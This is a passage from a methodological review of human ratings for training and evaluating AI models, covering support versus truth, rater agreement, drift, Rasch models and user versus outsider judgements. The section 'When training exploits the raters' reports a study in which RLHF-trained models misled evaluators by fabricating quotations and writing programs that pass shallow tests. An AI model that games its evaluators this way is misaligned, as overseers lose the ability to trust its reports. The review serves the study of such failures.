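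The raters for WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow judged whether evidence supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Two raters who see the same quotation beside an answer at least start from the same evidence. To judge truth, they would have to do independent research, which often requires expertise even with a search engine, as Nakano and colleagues point out.

Sparrow's results show that a narrower question can improve agreement. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge the same conversations in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 when raters checked specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice, and 0.37 when they judged whether the assistant had said anything harmful. But when people tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no specific rule addressed, so raters who followed the rules perfectly would have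 agreed with one another and missed all of these harms.

Raters can also approve false answers when asked whether an answer is supported. Menick and colleagues had raters judge GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two tests. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the second, they saw the same answer without the quotation, alongside correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and judged whether it was true. Raters marked 59.3% of the answers as both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% as true, so at least 36.9% were rated plausible and supported but not true.

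Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported, although they were supposed to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest that they knew these were. The instructions had not prepared them for slogans and fiction, so they could share a reading of "supported" that the researchers had not intended.

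Requiring a quotation also makes some true answers hard to give. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite could more easily support the false answer than the true one. It did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because it could quote an article that debunked the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues point out that no short quotation could establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A quotation can also be accurate but misleading, for example if it describes one study and the reader does not know that several others failed to reproduce the result.

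TruthfulQA exaggerates the problem, since its questions are written to elicit false answers. WebGPT did considerably better on it than GopherCite. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 without browsing. WebGPT could give evasive answers, which count as true but not informative, while GopherCite had to commit to an answer. But WebGPT also scored well above GopherCite's 22.2% on the combined measure, so training on judgements of support need not produce a system that does so badly.

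On more ordinary questions, supported answers seem more likely to be true. Glaese and colleagues checked the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow against outside sources and judged about 80% of its answers to be true or mostly true, and 63% to be entirely true. The entirely true share was 44% for an earlier version that could not search. Searching probably explains some of this improvement, so the test does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

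Asking raters whether the sources support an answer, rather than whether it is true, is a reasonable compromise when the sources are reliable and the question has a factual answer that someone has written down. Otherwise, even careful raters who agree with one another may reward false answers, and a developer who measures only support will not detect these errors.

### Teaching raters to agree

Raters can also pick up a shared error from their instructions or training. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, compared this process to countries developing different laws from their own precedents. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-sentence definitions, and each pair wrote instructions for scoring chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness.

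Two of the pairs rated 50 replies, discussed their disagreements and rated the same replies again, and repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then did the same with 50 new replies. Both pairs succeeded, but the members of each pair agreed with each other more than with the members of the other pair. Recordings of their discussions help explain why. When rating information content, one pair had decided to reward specific replies, while the other considered the number of sentences and whether the facts were correct.

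The researchers then gave each pair's instructions to different crowd workers. For information content, workers who followed the fourth pair's instructions agreed with one another most, with a kappa of 0.54. Their kappa with workers who followed the third, fifth and sixth pairs' instructions was between 0.15 and 0.20. A developer who had seen only the 0.54 would probably have chosen the fourth pair's instructions, although that kappa doesn't show that they captured information content better than the others.

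Lee and colleagues therefore warn against using reliability as a proxy for validity, or even for whether another team could reproduce the ratings. The study does not show which pair of raters was right, and a vague quality such as information content may have no single right definition. Appropriateness caused less trouble because even pairs who had never spoken understood it similarly.

WebGPT and GopherCite defined support differently, though it may seem clearer than information content. Each project's raters could therefore agree almost perfectly with one another and still contradict the other project's raters.

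### When training exploits the raters

The experiments on tone and citations tested answers from models that had not been trained to exploit those habits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of optimisation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

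The researchers trained one version on a reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. In a third experiment, they trained a model to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, after observing that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. In all three experiments, people then judged the answers that the models gave to 250 problems before and after training.

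Training made evaluators approve more answers but barely increased the share that were correct. In the table, a false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted. The researchers calculated false approval rates only for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
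|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The last column suggests that the errors were shared, since most evaluators got worse, not just a gullible few. In the programming results, evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with correctness. If their errors had been independent, their correlation with correctness should have been about $\sqrt{0.63}$, or 0.79. By a rough estimate using Spearman's correction, even averaging the verdicts of an unlimited number of evaluators would have raised the correlation with correctness from 0.49 to only about 0.62.

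The trained model's arguments are especially relevant to assistants that cite sources. Like the untrained model, it invented evidence or picked misleading fragments from the passage, but its evidence was more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. It also contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer, so checking an argument for consistency, which had been a good way to catch errors, worked less well after training.

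Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for answers that were actually correct. It improved at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have made the wrong answers more misleading. But the experiment does not separate mistakes in the original ratings from mistakes the reward model made when it imitated them.

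The three-minute limit probably made deception easier, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. The models are also small and several generations old, so the percentages are not estimates for current assistants. But they show that human approval can rise by several points while an assistant gets no better at its task.

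### What experts, time and sources can correct

Careful checking finds errors that ordinary raters miss. Hosking and colleagues spent more effort on each answer than their crowd workers did, and so found factual errors in more than ten times as many assertive answers. The workers could have looked up the same facts, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, so they had little reason to spend long on each one.

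Crowd workers can also agree with one another but not with experts. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, an earlier study of automatic summaries, in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. A developer could have collected many more crowd ratings without getting any closer to the experts' view.

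More effort does not always help, though. In the programming experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They still made more mistakes, because the wrong programs now tended to pass the kind of tests people wrote. Access to the source was also not enough for evaluators who checked an argument against a passage and found the misleading fragment it quoted. They would have had to read the rest of the passage to see that the fragment was misleading.

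When experts and users disagree, either group may be right. Three experts reviewed 100 votes from Search Arena and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The experts may have checked more carefully, but only the users knew what they had wanted from their questions. A developer has good reason to trust the experts on whether a cited page supports a claim, but much weaker reason to overrule the user on whether the answer was useful.

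## Changes in ratings over time

A reward model learns from ratings that people gave weeks or months apart, and someone who preferred one answer in March may prefer the other in June. Some of these reversals are random error, while others come from rater drift, a lasting change in how strictly, how consistently or by what criteria a person rates. Drift can make an assistant seem to improve or decline when only the rater has changed.

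### Asking the same person twice

A test–retest study measures short-run consistency by having each person rate the same answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small one in which participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but it retrieved nine entries from a profile of the participant for one and had no profile information for the other. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

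The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). When they first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they first called it "slightly better".

These figures slightly understate the participants' consistency. Participants could declare a tie, and a tie in the second session counted as not repeating the choice, even though it is only one step from "slightly better". Since about 18% of the study's judgements were ties, someone answering at random in the second session would have repeated a choice about 41% of the time, not half. The sample is also so small that the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

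The researchers nevertheless decided that slight preferences were too unstable to use, and kept only 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a winner. That may have wasted useful data, since a choice that people repeat 59% of the time still provides some evidence, even if it is weak. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence comparisons improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

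Experts in SciArena, the platform for questions about scientific literature, were much more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues had them judge answers again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time (weighted kappa 0.91). Different experts had agreed with one another 82% of the time. If experts differed only through random lapses, these two rates would be the same, so about two-thirds of the disagreement between experts seems to come from lasting differences in what they value or know.

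The gap is widest in the humanities and social sciences, where experts agreed with themselves 96% of the time but with one another only 78% of the time. In healthcare the figures were 91% and 87%. Having each humanities expert vote more carefully would probably do little to increase agreement among them. Some experts may have remembered their earlier votes, though, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

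### Similar prompts and identical answers

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases where the same annotator had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. They counted two scores as conflicting if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the median annotator, 56.4% of these pairs conflicted.

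Across the whole dataset, however, only 136 of 683 pairs (20%) conflicted. The median weights annotators equally, whether they supplied one pair or fifty, so those who supplied most of the pairs must have been far more consistent than the typical annotator.

Most of the conflicts were not true test–retest failures either, because only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had both identical prompts and identical replies. In another 70, annotators scored different replies to the same prompt, and they may have had good reason to score them differently.

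Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 conflicts in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache scores of 89 and 15. Based on their own reading of each exchange, the researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Because they chose cases where the scores conflicted, the 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves.

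In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. No prompts were repeated, so the researchers compared scores within seven pairs of similar prompts. The median annotator's scores conflicted in 36.7% of pairs. But the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs, so some of these differences were appropriate. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. These scores show how much wording matters, rather than how much annotators change their minds over time.

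Both datasets lean towards questions of value, on which many people have no settled opinion. A rater checking whether a page gives a particular date has much less reason to change their answer, so neither rate should be applied to judgements about whether a source supports a claim.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change which responses are rewarded. PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because someone who scores every prompt 100 never gives conflicting scores and has the highest possible average. A developer who filters for consistency may therefore select people who use only one end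 of the scale.

### Why a rater's standards change

Practice and fatigue can change a rater's accuracy within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs, with the order recorded. On average, the workers were right 94.9% of the time. One worker improved over the first few photographs, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker as an example of drift, so the pattern may not be typical. Naming the object in a photograph takes seconds, while WebGPT's contractors spent ten minutes on each comparison and had more opportunity to tire.

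Raters may also implicitly compare each case with the one before it, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) note in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. An adequate answer might get 4 out of 5 after a poor one and 3 after an excellent one. If the order is random, these effects tend to cancel out. But if the assistant steadily improves, each answer follows better answers than it would have a few months earlier, and raters may raise their standards without noticing. Average scores could then stay at 4 while the assistant improves.

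Raters may also change how they interpret their instructions. In the OpenAI summarisation project, labellers discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers showed them cases where they had disagreed. Such discussions can correct misunderstandings, but they can also spread a new interpretation to everyone at once. The project also hired new labellers and dismissed the weakest over time, and turnover like this can change a group's average standard even if each labeller's own standard stays the same.

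*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes prolonged strain as another cause. Raters who also label disturbing material, for example, may begin to prefer different answers. This would add random error if strain affected each rater differently, but shared error if it persistently pushed many raters in the same direction. The paper describes how to test this but does not measure any such change.

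A fall in agreement between raters is poor evidence of drift, because the answers may have become harder to tell apart. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time in the most favourable cases and 65% in the least favourable. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning. The first reward model's training data included none of these comparisons, while the final model's included more than 8,000. Agreement would probably have fallen during the project even if the labellers had not changed.

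### The many-facet Rasch model

Lower ratings can come from a stricter rater or a worse assistant, and researchers need a statistical model with a separate term for each to tell them apart. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989 and which is common in assessing essays and other performances. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a task close to rating an assistant. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

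The model describes the odds that a rater gives a score of $k$ instead of the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \lambda_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of criterion $d$, which is higher if raters seldom give good scores for it. $\lambda_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. All four terms are in logits, the unit of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. If one rater is a logit stricter than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher score are about 2.7 times lower.

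This model can work even when two raters give different scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that raters with very different severities should give different scores, but each rater must interpret the criteria consistently. If a strict rater is equally strict with every answer, the model can subtract the strictness. It can't do this for a rater who is strict about citations one week and about length the next, because that rater has no single severity.

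Cong and colleagues found that the model distinguished the summaries fairly well, with a reliability of 0.859, but its predictions of individual human scores were typically off by nearly 0.9 points. The model had a single severity estimate for each rater across the whole project. If a rater had grown stricter halfway through, the change would have appeared partly as a difference between summaries and partly as unexplained error.

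Adding a rater-by-time term allows severity to change:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \lambda_j - \gamma_{jt} - \tau_k.$$

The new term, $\gamma_{jt}$, is how much stricter rater $j$ is in period $t$ than in the first period, so it is zero in the first period. Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater's ability to tell good from bad change smoothly over a series of ratings. In a simplified version of their model, a factor $\phi_{jt}$ multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. A smaller factor makes the rater's scores depend less on quality, as might happen when the rater is tired.

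### A stricter rater and a falling score

Suppose two raters each check a large batch of new answers every week and mark each one acceptable or not. With one criterion and two options, we can set the difficulty and threshold to zero, so the log-odds of acceptance are quality minus severity. Every answer has a quality of 2, and both raters start with a severity of 0, so each initially accepts $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of the answers. Rater A's severity stays the same, while Rater B's rises by one logit in the second week and another in the third.

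| Week | Rater A accepts | Rater B accepts | Combined | Quality estimated with constant severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 81% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 1.5 |

The combined acceptance rate falls by 19 points although the assistant has not changed. The ordinary Rasch model does not correct for this. If it is fitted with one quality for each week's answers and one severity for each rater, it estimates that B is about 1.2 logits stricter than A throughout, and the rest of the change appears as a fall of more than one logit in the assistant's quality. For a gap of that size, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would prefer a first-week answer to a third-week one about 78% of the time. A developer who had released a new version in the second week might withdraw it because of this false decline.

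A reward model trained on these labels could make a similar mistake. If the first week's answers were about cooking and the third week's were about tax, the reward model could learn to give answers about tax lower scores. If the new version wrote shorter paragraphs, it could learn to give answers with short paragraphs lower scores.

The raters' individual records do show that something is wrong. The ordinary model expects A to accept 94%, 89% and 81% of answers over the three weeks, but A accepts 88% each week. B accepts more answers than expected in the first week and fewer in the third. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit like this as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality being measured, not as a reason to change the model until it fits.

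But it is impossible to tell from the records which rater changed. Suppose instead that quality fell from 2 to 1 to 0, B's standards stayed the same, and A became one logit more lenient each week. Every percentage in the first three columns of results would be the same. In general, adding the same amount to the quality of all of a week's answers and to the severity of all of its raters leaves every predicted rating unchanged. However many new answers the raters judge, the time term cannot separate changes in quality from changes in severity unless raters also judge some of the same answers in different weeks.

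### What comparisons do and do not cancel

Comparisons avoid part of the problem. A rater who grows stricter thinks less of both answers equally, so the change cancels out, just as a fixed difference in generosity does. In the example above, B would have kept preferring the same answers with the same probabilities. Comparisons therefore suit long projects in which raters may become stricter or more lenient.

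A change in criteria does not cancel, because it can affect the two answers differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* expresses this by letting the reward depend on the rater's state $s$ at the time:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A\mid s)-r(B\mid s)\big).$$

Suppose answer $A$ deserves 3 points for support and 1 for completeness, while answer $B$ deserves 1 for support and 4 for completeness. In January a rater gives support a weight of 0.7 and completeness a weight of 0.3. Answer $A$ scores 2.4 and $B$ scores 1.9, so the rater prefers $A$ 62% of the time. By June, after months of reading well-sourced but incomplete answers, the rater has changed the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Now $A$ scores 1.8 and $B$ scores 2.8, and the rater prefers $A$ only 27% of the time.

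If half the labels come from each month, raters choose $A$ 45% of the time overall, and the reward model scores $B$ about 0.2 points higher. That gap matches neither the January standard nor the June one. WebGPT's contractors also had to weigh several qualities against one another, and their weights could easily have shifted in the same way.

Losing concentration has a milder effect. If a tired rater perceives only half the difference between two answers, a two-point gap counts as one point, and the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time instead of 88%. Extra labels can make up for this loss, as they can for random flips.

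### Evidence from preference data and essays

Few developers have published measurements of drift in the collection of preference data, but OpenAI did so for its summarisation project. Its researchers warned that "labeler drift" could gradually change the criteria people used and so make some models' summaries more or less popular. To watch for it, they included in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them, and tracked how often labellers preferred each kind.

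The paper reports that this preference rate stayed relatively constant, within noise, but gives no figures. This is mildly reassuring, though the check could have missed a change in criteria that helped one kind of summary in some comparisons and hurt it in others. For example, a labeller might have begun to care more about accuracy and less about style, but still chosen the human summaries just as often. The check also tracked the labellers as a group, so it could have missed one person coming to like human summaries more while another came to like them less.

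Outsiders can seldom carry out such checks. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and what raters had seen before. Without identifiers, a researcher can't tell whether ratings changed because the same raters judged differently or because the developer used different raters.

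Drift has a much longer record in essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes drift among human essay graders as extensively documented, and uses the tools developed to study those graders on language models that grade essays. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam (ENEM), on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Most of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

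Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of the models in five cases, and severity changed every time, by up to 133 points. The largest change was enough to make a group of students appear to have declined when only the grader was different. Correlations with human scores are a poor guide to differences in severity. All the models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the ENEM essays, although the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart.

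These numbers are a poor guide to how much human raters drift. On the English essays, two trained human graders differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A new model version also replaces the old one abruptly, whereas a person usually changes gradually. The results are more relevant to developers who use language models instead of human raters, because an update can change the standard for every label at once.

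### Anchors and control charts

The usual way to detect drift is to have raters score some of the same answers, called anchors, again at intervals. Since the quality of these answers cannot change, any change in their scores must come from the raters. In the earlier example, if B's acceptance rate for a set of old answers had also fallen from 88% to 50% while A's stayed at 88%, this would have shown that B had changed.

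Anchors can also fix the scale of a Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol started from 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings of how hateful it was. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from those ratings, then estimated the severity of language models on the same scale. A developer could do the same with well-studied answers and re-estimate each rater's severity every month.

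The number of anchors a developer needs depends on the size of the change and the kind of rating. Sunkavalli found that having the models rescore a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Reusing the same essays helps because comparing each essay's new score with its old one removes the effect of differences in quality between essays. Yes/no labels carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so detecting a change in them takes more anchors.

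A control chart helps decide whether a change in the anchors' ratings is larger than chance would explain. Walter Shewhart devised the method in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The developer plots each rater's result every week, with a line at the usual level and limits three standard errors above and below it. If a rater normally accepts 88% of 100 anchors, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

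and the limits are about 78% and 98%. Rater B's 73% in the second week would fall below the lower limit. With only 20 anchors, the lower limit would be about 66%, and the chart would not have raised an alarm until the third week.

With limits this wide, a stable rater's result falls outside them about once in 370 checks, so a developer who checked 50 raters every week would expect a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. The wide limits also make small changes slow to detect. If a rater's true acceptance rate dropped from 88% to 84% and stayed there, the weekly result would fall below the limit only about once in 17 weeks.

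A cumulative sum chart catches small, lasting changes sooner by adding up the shortfalls. If $x_t$ is the percentage accepted in week $t$, the developer calculates

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (88 - x_t) - 1.6\big)$$

and investigates when $C_t$ exceeds 13, or about four standard errors. Subtracting 1.6 each week, half a standard error, stops small random shortfalls from accumulating. At a steady 84%, the sum grows by 2.4 points a week and passes 13 in the sixth week. A second sum can track changes in the other direction.

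Charting each rater's scores separately helps to identify the cause of a change. If only one rater's scores shift, that person has probably become stricter, tired or confused about an instruction. If everyone's scores shift in the same week, the developer might look for a change in the instructions or a discussion that spread a new interpretation. The group's average can also change because some raters left and others joined, even if each rater's scores stay level.

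For comparisons, the anchors should include pairs in which one answer is better supported and the other is more complete. If a pair has an obvious winner, raters would still choose it even if they had completely changed how they weigh support against completeness. A hundred ratings of pairs like the one in the January and June example, where preference for $A$ fell by 35 points, would reveal the change even if the raters' average severity had stayed the same.

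People, unlike the models in Sunkavalli's study, may recognise an answer and repeat their earlier rating from memory. Developers can reduce this risk by waiting several weeks between ratings, mixing unmarked anchors with new answers, and using enough anchors that nobody sees the same one often. SciArena's interval was two weeks, compared with three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but scientists may well remember an answer about their own field for more than two weeks.

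## Rating a transcript and rating one's own conversation

Anchors reveal drift because several people, or one person several times, can rate the same answer, but a user's conversation happens only once. The user brings a need, puts it in their own words, and decides what to ask next after reading each reply. WebGPT's contractors, like most raters whose agreement researchers have measured, judged answers to somebody else's questions. Developers who train on such ratings assume that outsiders can tell what would have satisfied the user.

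### Three set-ups

The cheapest way to rate a conversational assistant is to judge one reply in a fixed context. Researchers usually take an excerpt from a conversation between two people, have the assistant write the next reply, and show raters both (Finch and Choi, 2020, *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*). WebGPT's comparisons worked in much the same way, with a single question as the context. Every assistant gets the same context, and any number of people can rate the result. But raters cannot tell from one reply whether an assistant repeats itself, forgets what the user said earlier, or recovers from a misunderstanding.

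Raters can see those faults in a finished transcript. One person talks with the assistant, and an outsider reads the whole conversation and scores it or compares it with another. The outsider still has no control over the conversation's direction, and never learns what the user would have asked if a reply had been different.

In interactive evaluation, people talk with the assistant themselves and rate each reply, the whole conversation, or both. This takes more time than static evaluation, and researchers have used it less. Finch and Choi reviewed 20 papers published from 2018 to 2020 on open-ended chatbots. Sixteen used static evaluation, and only two had people rate their own conversations.

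The user and the outsider know different things. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out, and it answers one month, citing a government page. An outsider can take as long as necessary to open the page and confirm that it supports the answer. But the page covers rolling tenancies, and the tenant has a fixed-term contract that she did not mention. If she notices the mismatch, she knows that the answer is useless to her, while the outsider may give it full marks. However, she asked because she did not know the answer, so she may miss the mismatch, click thumbs up, and discover the problem weeks later.

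### How closely outsiders match users

Finch and Choi compared the two kinds of rating on 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. Users had rated their own conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose 20 with each score. One of the researchers, with more than three years of experience with dialogue systems, then rated the same conversations without having taken part in them.

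Cohen's kappa between the expert and the users was 0.13. Since the users' scores were evenly spread, chance agreement was 20%, so the expert gave the same score as the user in only about 30 of the 100 conversations. When the researchers grouped the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), kappa rose to 0.22, which corresponds to about 60% agreement. The expert was also harsher, putting 56 conversations in the low group compared with the users' 40.

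The kappa is surprisingly low for a sample with so many very good and very bad conversations, but with only one expert, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the expert being an outsider and how much from that person's tastes.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used more raters. They started with 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to show empathy. The original participants had each received an emotion and a situation to act out, exchanged messages with the chatbots, and rated them. The researchers then collected three ratings of each conversation from crowd workers who saw only the transcript.

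These outsiders barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with those of the users who had held the conversations. The users also rated happy and unhappy scenarios differently, a pattern the outsiders missed.

Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders' assessments do not effectively reflect users' experience. Yet GPT-4 also judged the conversations from outside, and its ratings correlated with the users' at 0.58 when it was given detailed instructions. The transcripts must therefore have contained more evidence of what users thought than the crowd workers picked up.

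Random error in the workers' ratings explains much of the difference. If the 0.32 correlation is based on averages of three workers' overall ratings, the reliability of those averages is about 0.27 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation to $0.32/\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.62, so a much larger panel might have agreed with users about as well as GPT-4 did.

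Users and human outsiders agreed much more closely on average ratings for whole chatbots, with a correlation of 0.97. But one chatbot that both groups rate very differently from the rest can produce a correlation that high. The rank correlation was only 0.61, and the outsiders' ratings clearly separated just one chatbot from the others. A reward model learns from individual conversations, where the correlation was 0.32.

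*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) shows which qualities outsiders can judge consistently. Crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They rated 18 qualities while imagining themselves as the person seeking a film. After quality checks, 117 workers remained, and each conversation had about five ratings.

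One worker's rating had a reliability of 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging about five ratings raised reliability to 0.69 for accuracy and for satisfaction, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require ten workers for satisfaction and 30 for humanness.

The paper also reports a stricter coefficient, a one-way intraclass correlation, which was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to some workers being harsher than others. That explanation is doubtful because the coefficients of 0.30 and 0.12 also count differences in harshness as error, as does alpha, which was 0.28 for accuracy. In a design like this one, the three kinds of coefficient should have similar values, so the zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the model.

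Workers' ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the recommender again were so closely correlated that the workers seem to have been rating a single overall impression, which researchers call a halo effect. The people who had asked for films did not rate the conversations on the same questionnaire, so the study can show how well outsiders agree with one another but not whether they judged the seekers' experience correctly.

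*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a related pattern with agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. A language model played the user and knew everything the user needed. Two human annotators rated 990 results on the same five-point scale, working from the dialogue, the final answer and the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs. They agreed more with a second model that judged from outside the conversation (weighted kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user. But the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures, so a developer who chose between the two models by their agreement with human annotators would have picked the one that separated them less well.

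None of these systems answered questions from documents, and in two of the studies quality depended largely on how the conversation felt. The most direct evidence about retrieval comes from Search Arena, where experts and users agreed 68% of the time in a sample of only 100 votes. Outsiders would probably be better at judging whether a page supports a claim than at judging empathy.

### What raters notice during a conversation

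Taking part in the conversation also changes which faults a rater notices. Smith, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), using variants of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook AI Research. Crowd workers played a character from a short description and exchanged six messages each with a chatbot.

In one method, the worker saw two replies at every turn, one from each model, and chose which to continue with. In another, an outsider read two finished conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. In a third, the worker talked with a single model and scored it from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows how often each method favoured the full BlenderBot, which the researchers expected to be better, when the question was about general preference. The figures for replies exclude the chatbot's opening message.

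| BlenderBot compared with | User chooses each reply | Outsider compares transcripts | User scores at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version that could write shorter replies | 67% | 77% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| A version without training on dialogue | 82% | 70% | 71% |

The version without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Users noticed this more during the conversation than outsiders did when reading the transcript afterwards. The gap was wider when they were asked which chatbot sounded more human. Users chose BlenderBot's reply 84% of the time, while outsiders chose its transcript 54% of the time. Outsiders were better at noticing differences in length, which are easy to see when two whole conversations are side by side.

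Neither group's judgement is better in general. A user of a retrieval assistant may notice at once that it has misread the question, while an outsider with the whole transcript is better placed to notice that it cites the same page for six different claims. These chatbots did not retrieve anything, so the percentages are only a guide to what to look for.

Scores for a whole conversation also depend on when things went wrong. Smith and colleagues compared workers' labels for individual replies with their final scores and found that labels for later replies generally predicted the final score more strongly. An assistant that gives a false answer early and closes with a clear, friendly summary might therefore get a better rating than one that makes the same mistake at the end.

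In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), Amazon researchers found the same effect of position in spoken conversations. Real users rated 687 conversations with a voice assistant. An internal annotator marked each of the assistant's replies as acceptable or faulty and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers treated 87 conversations with paid users in the same way.

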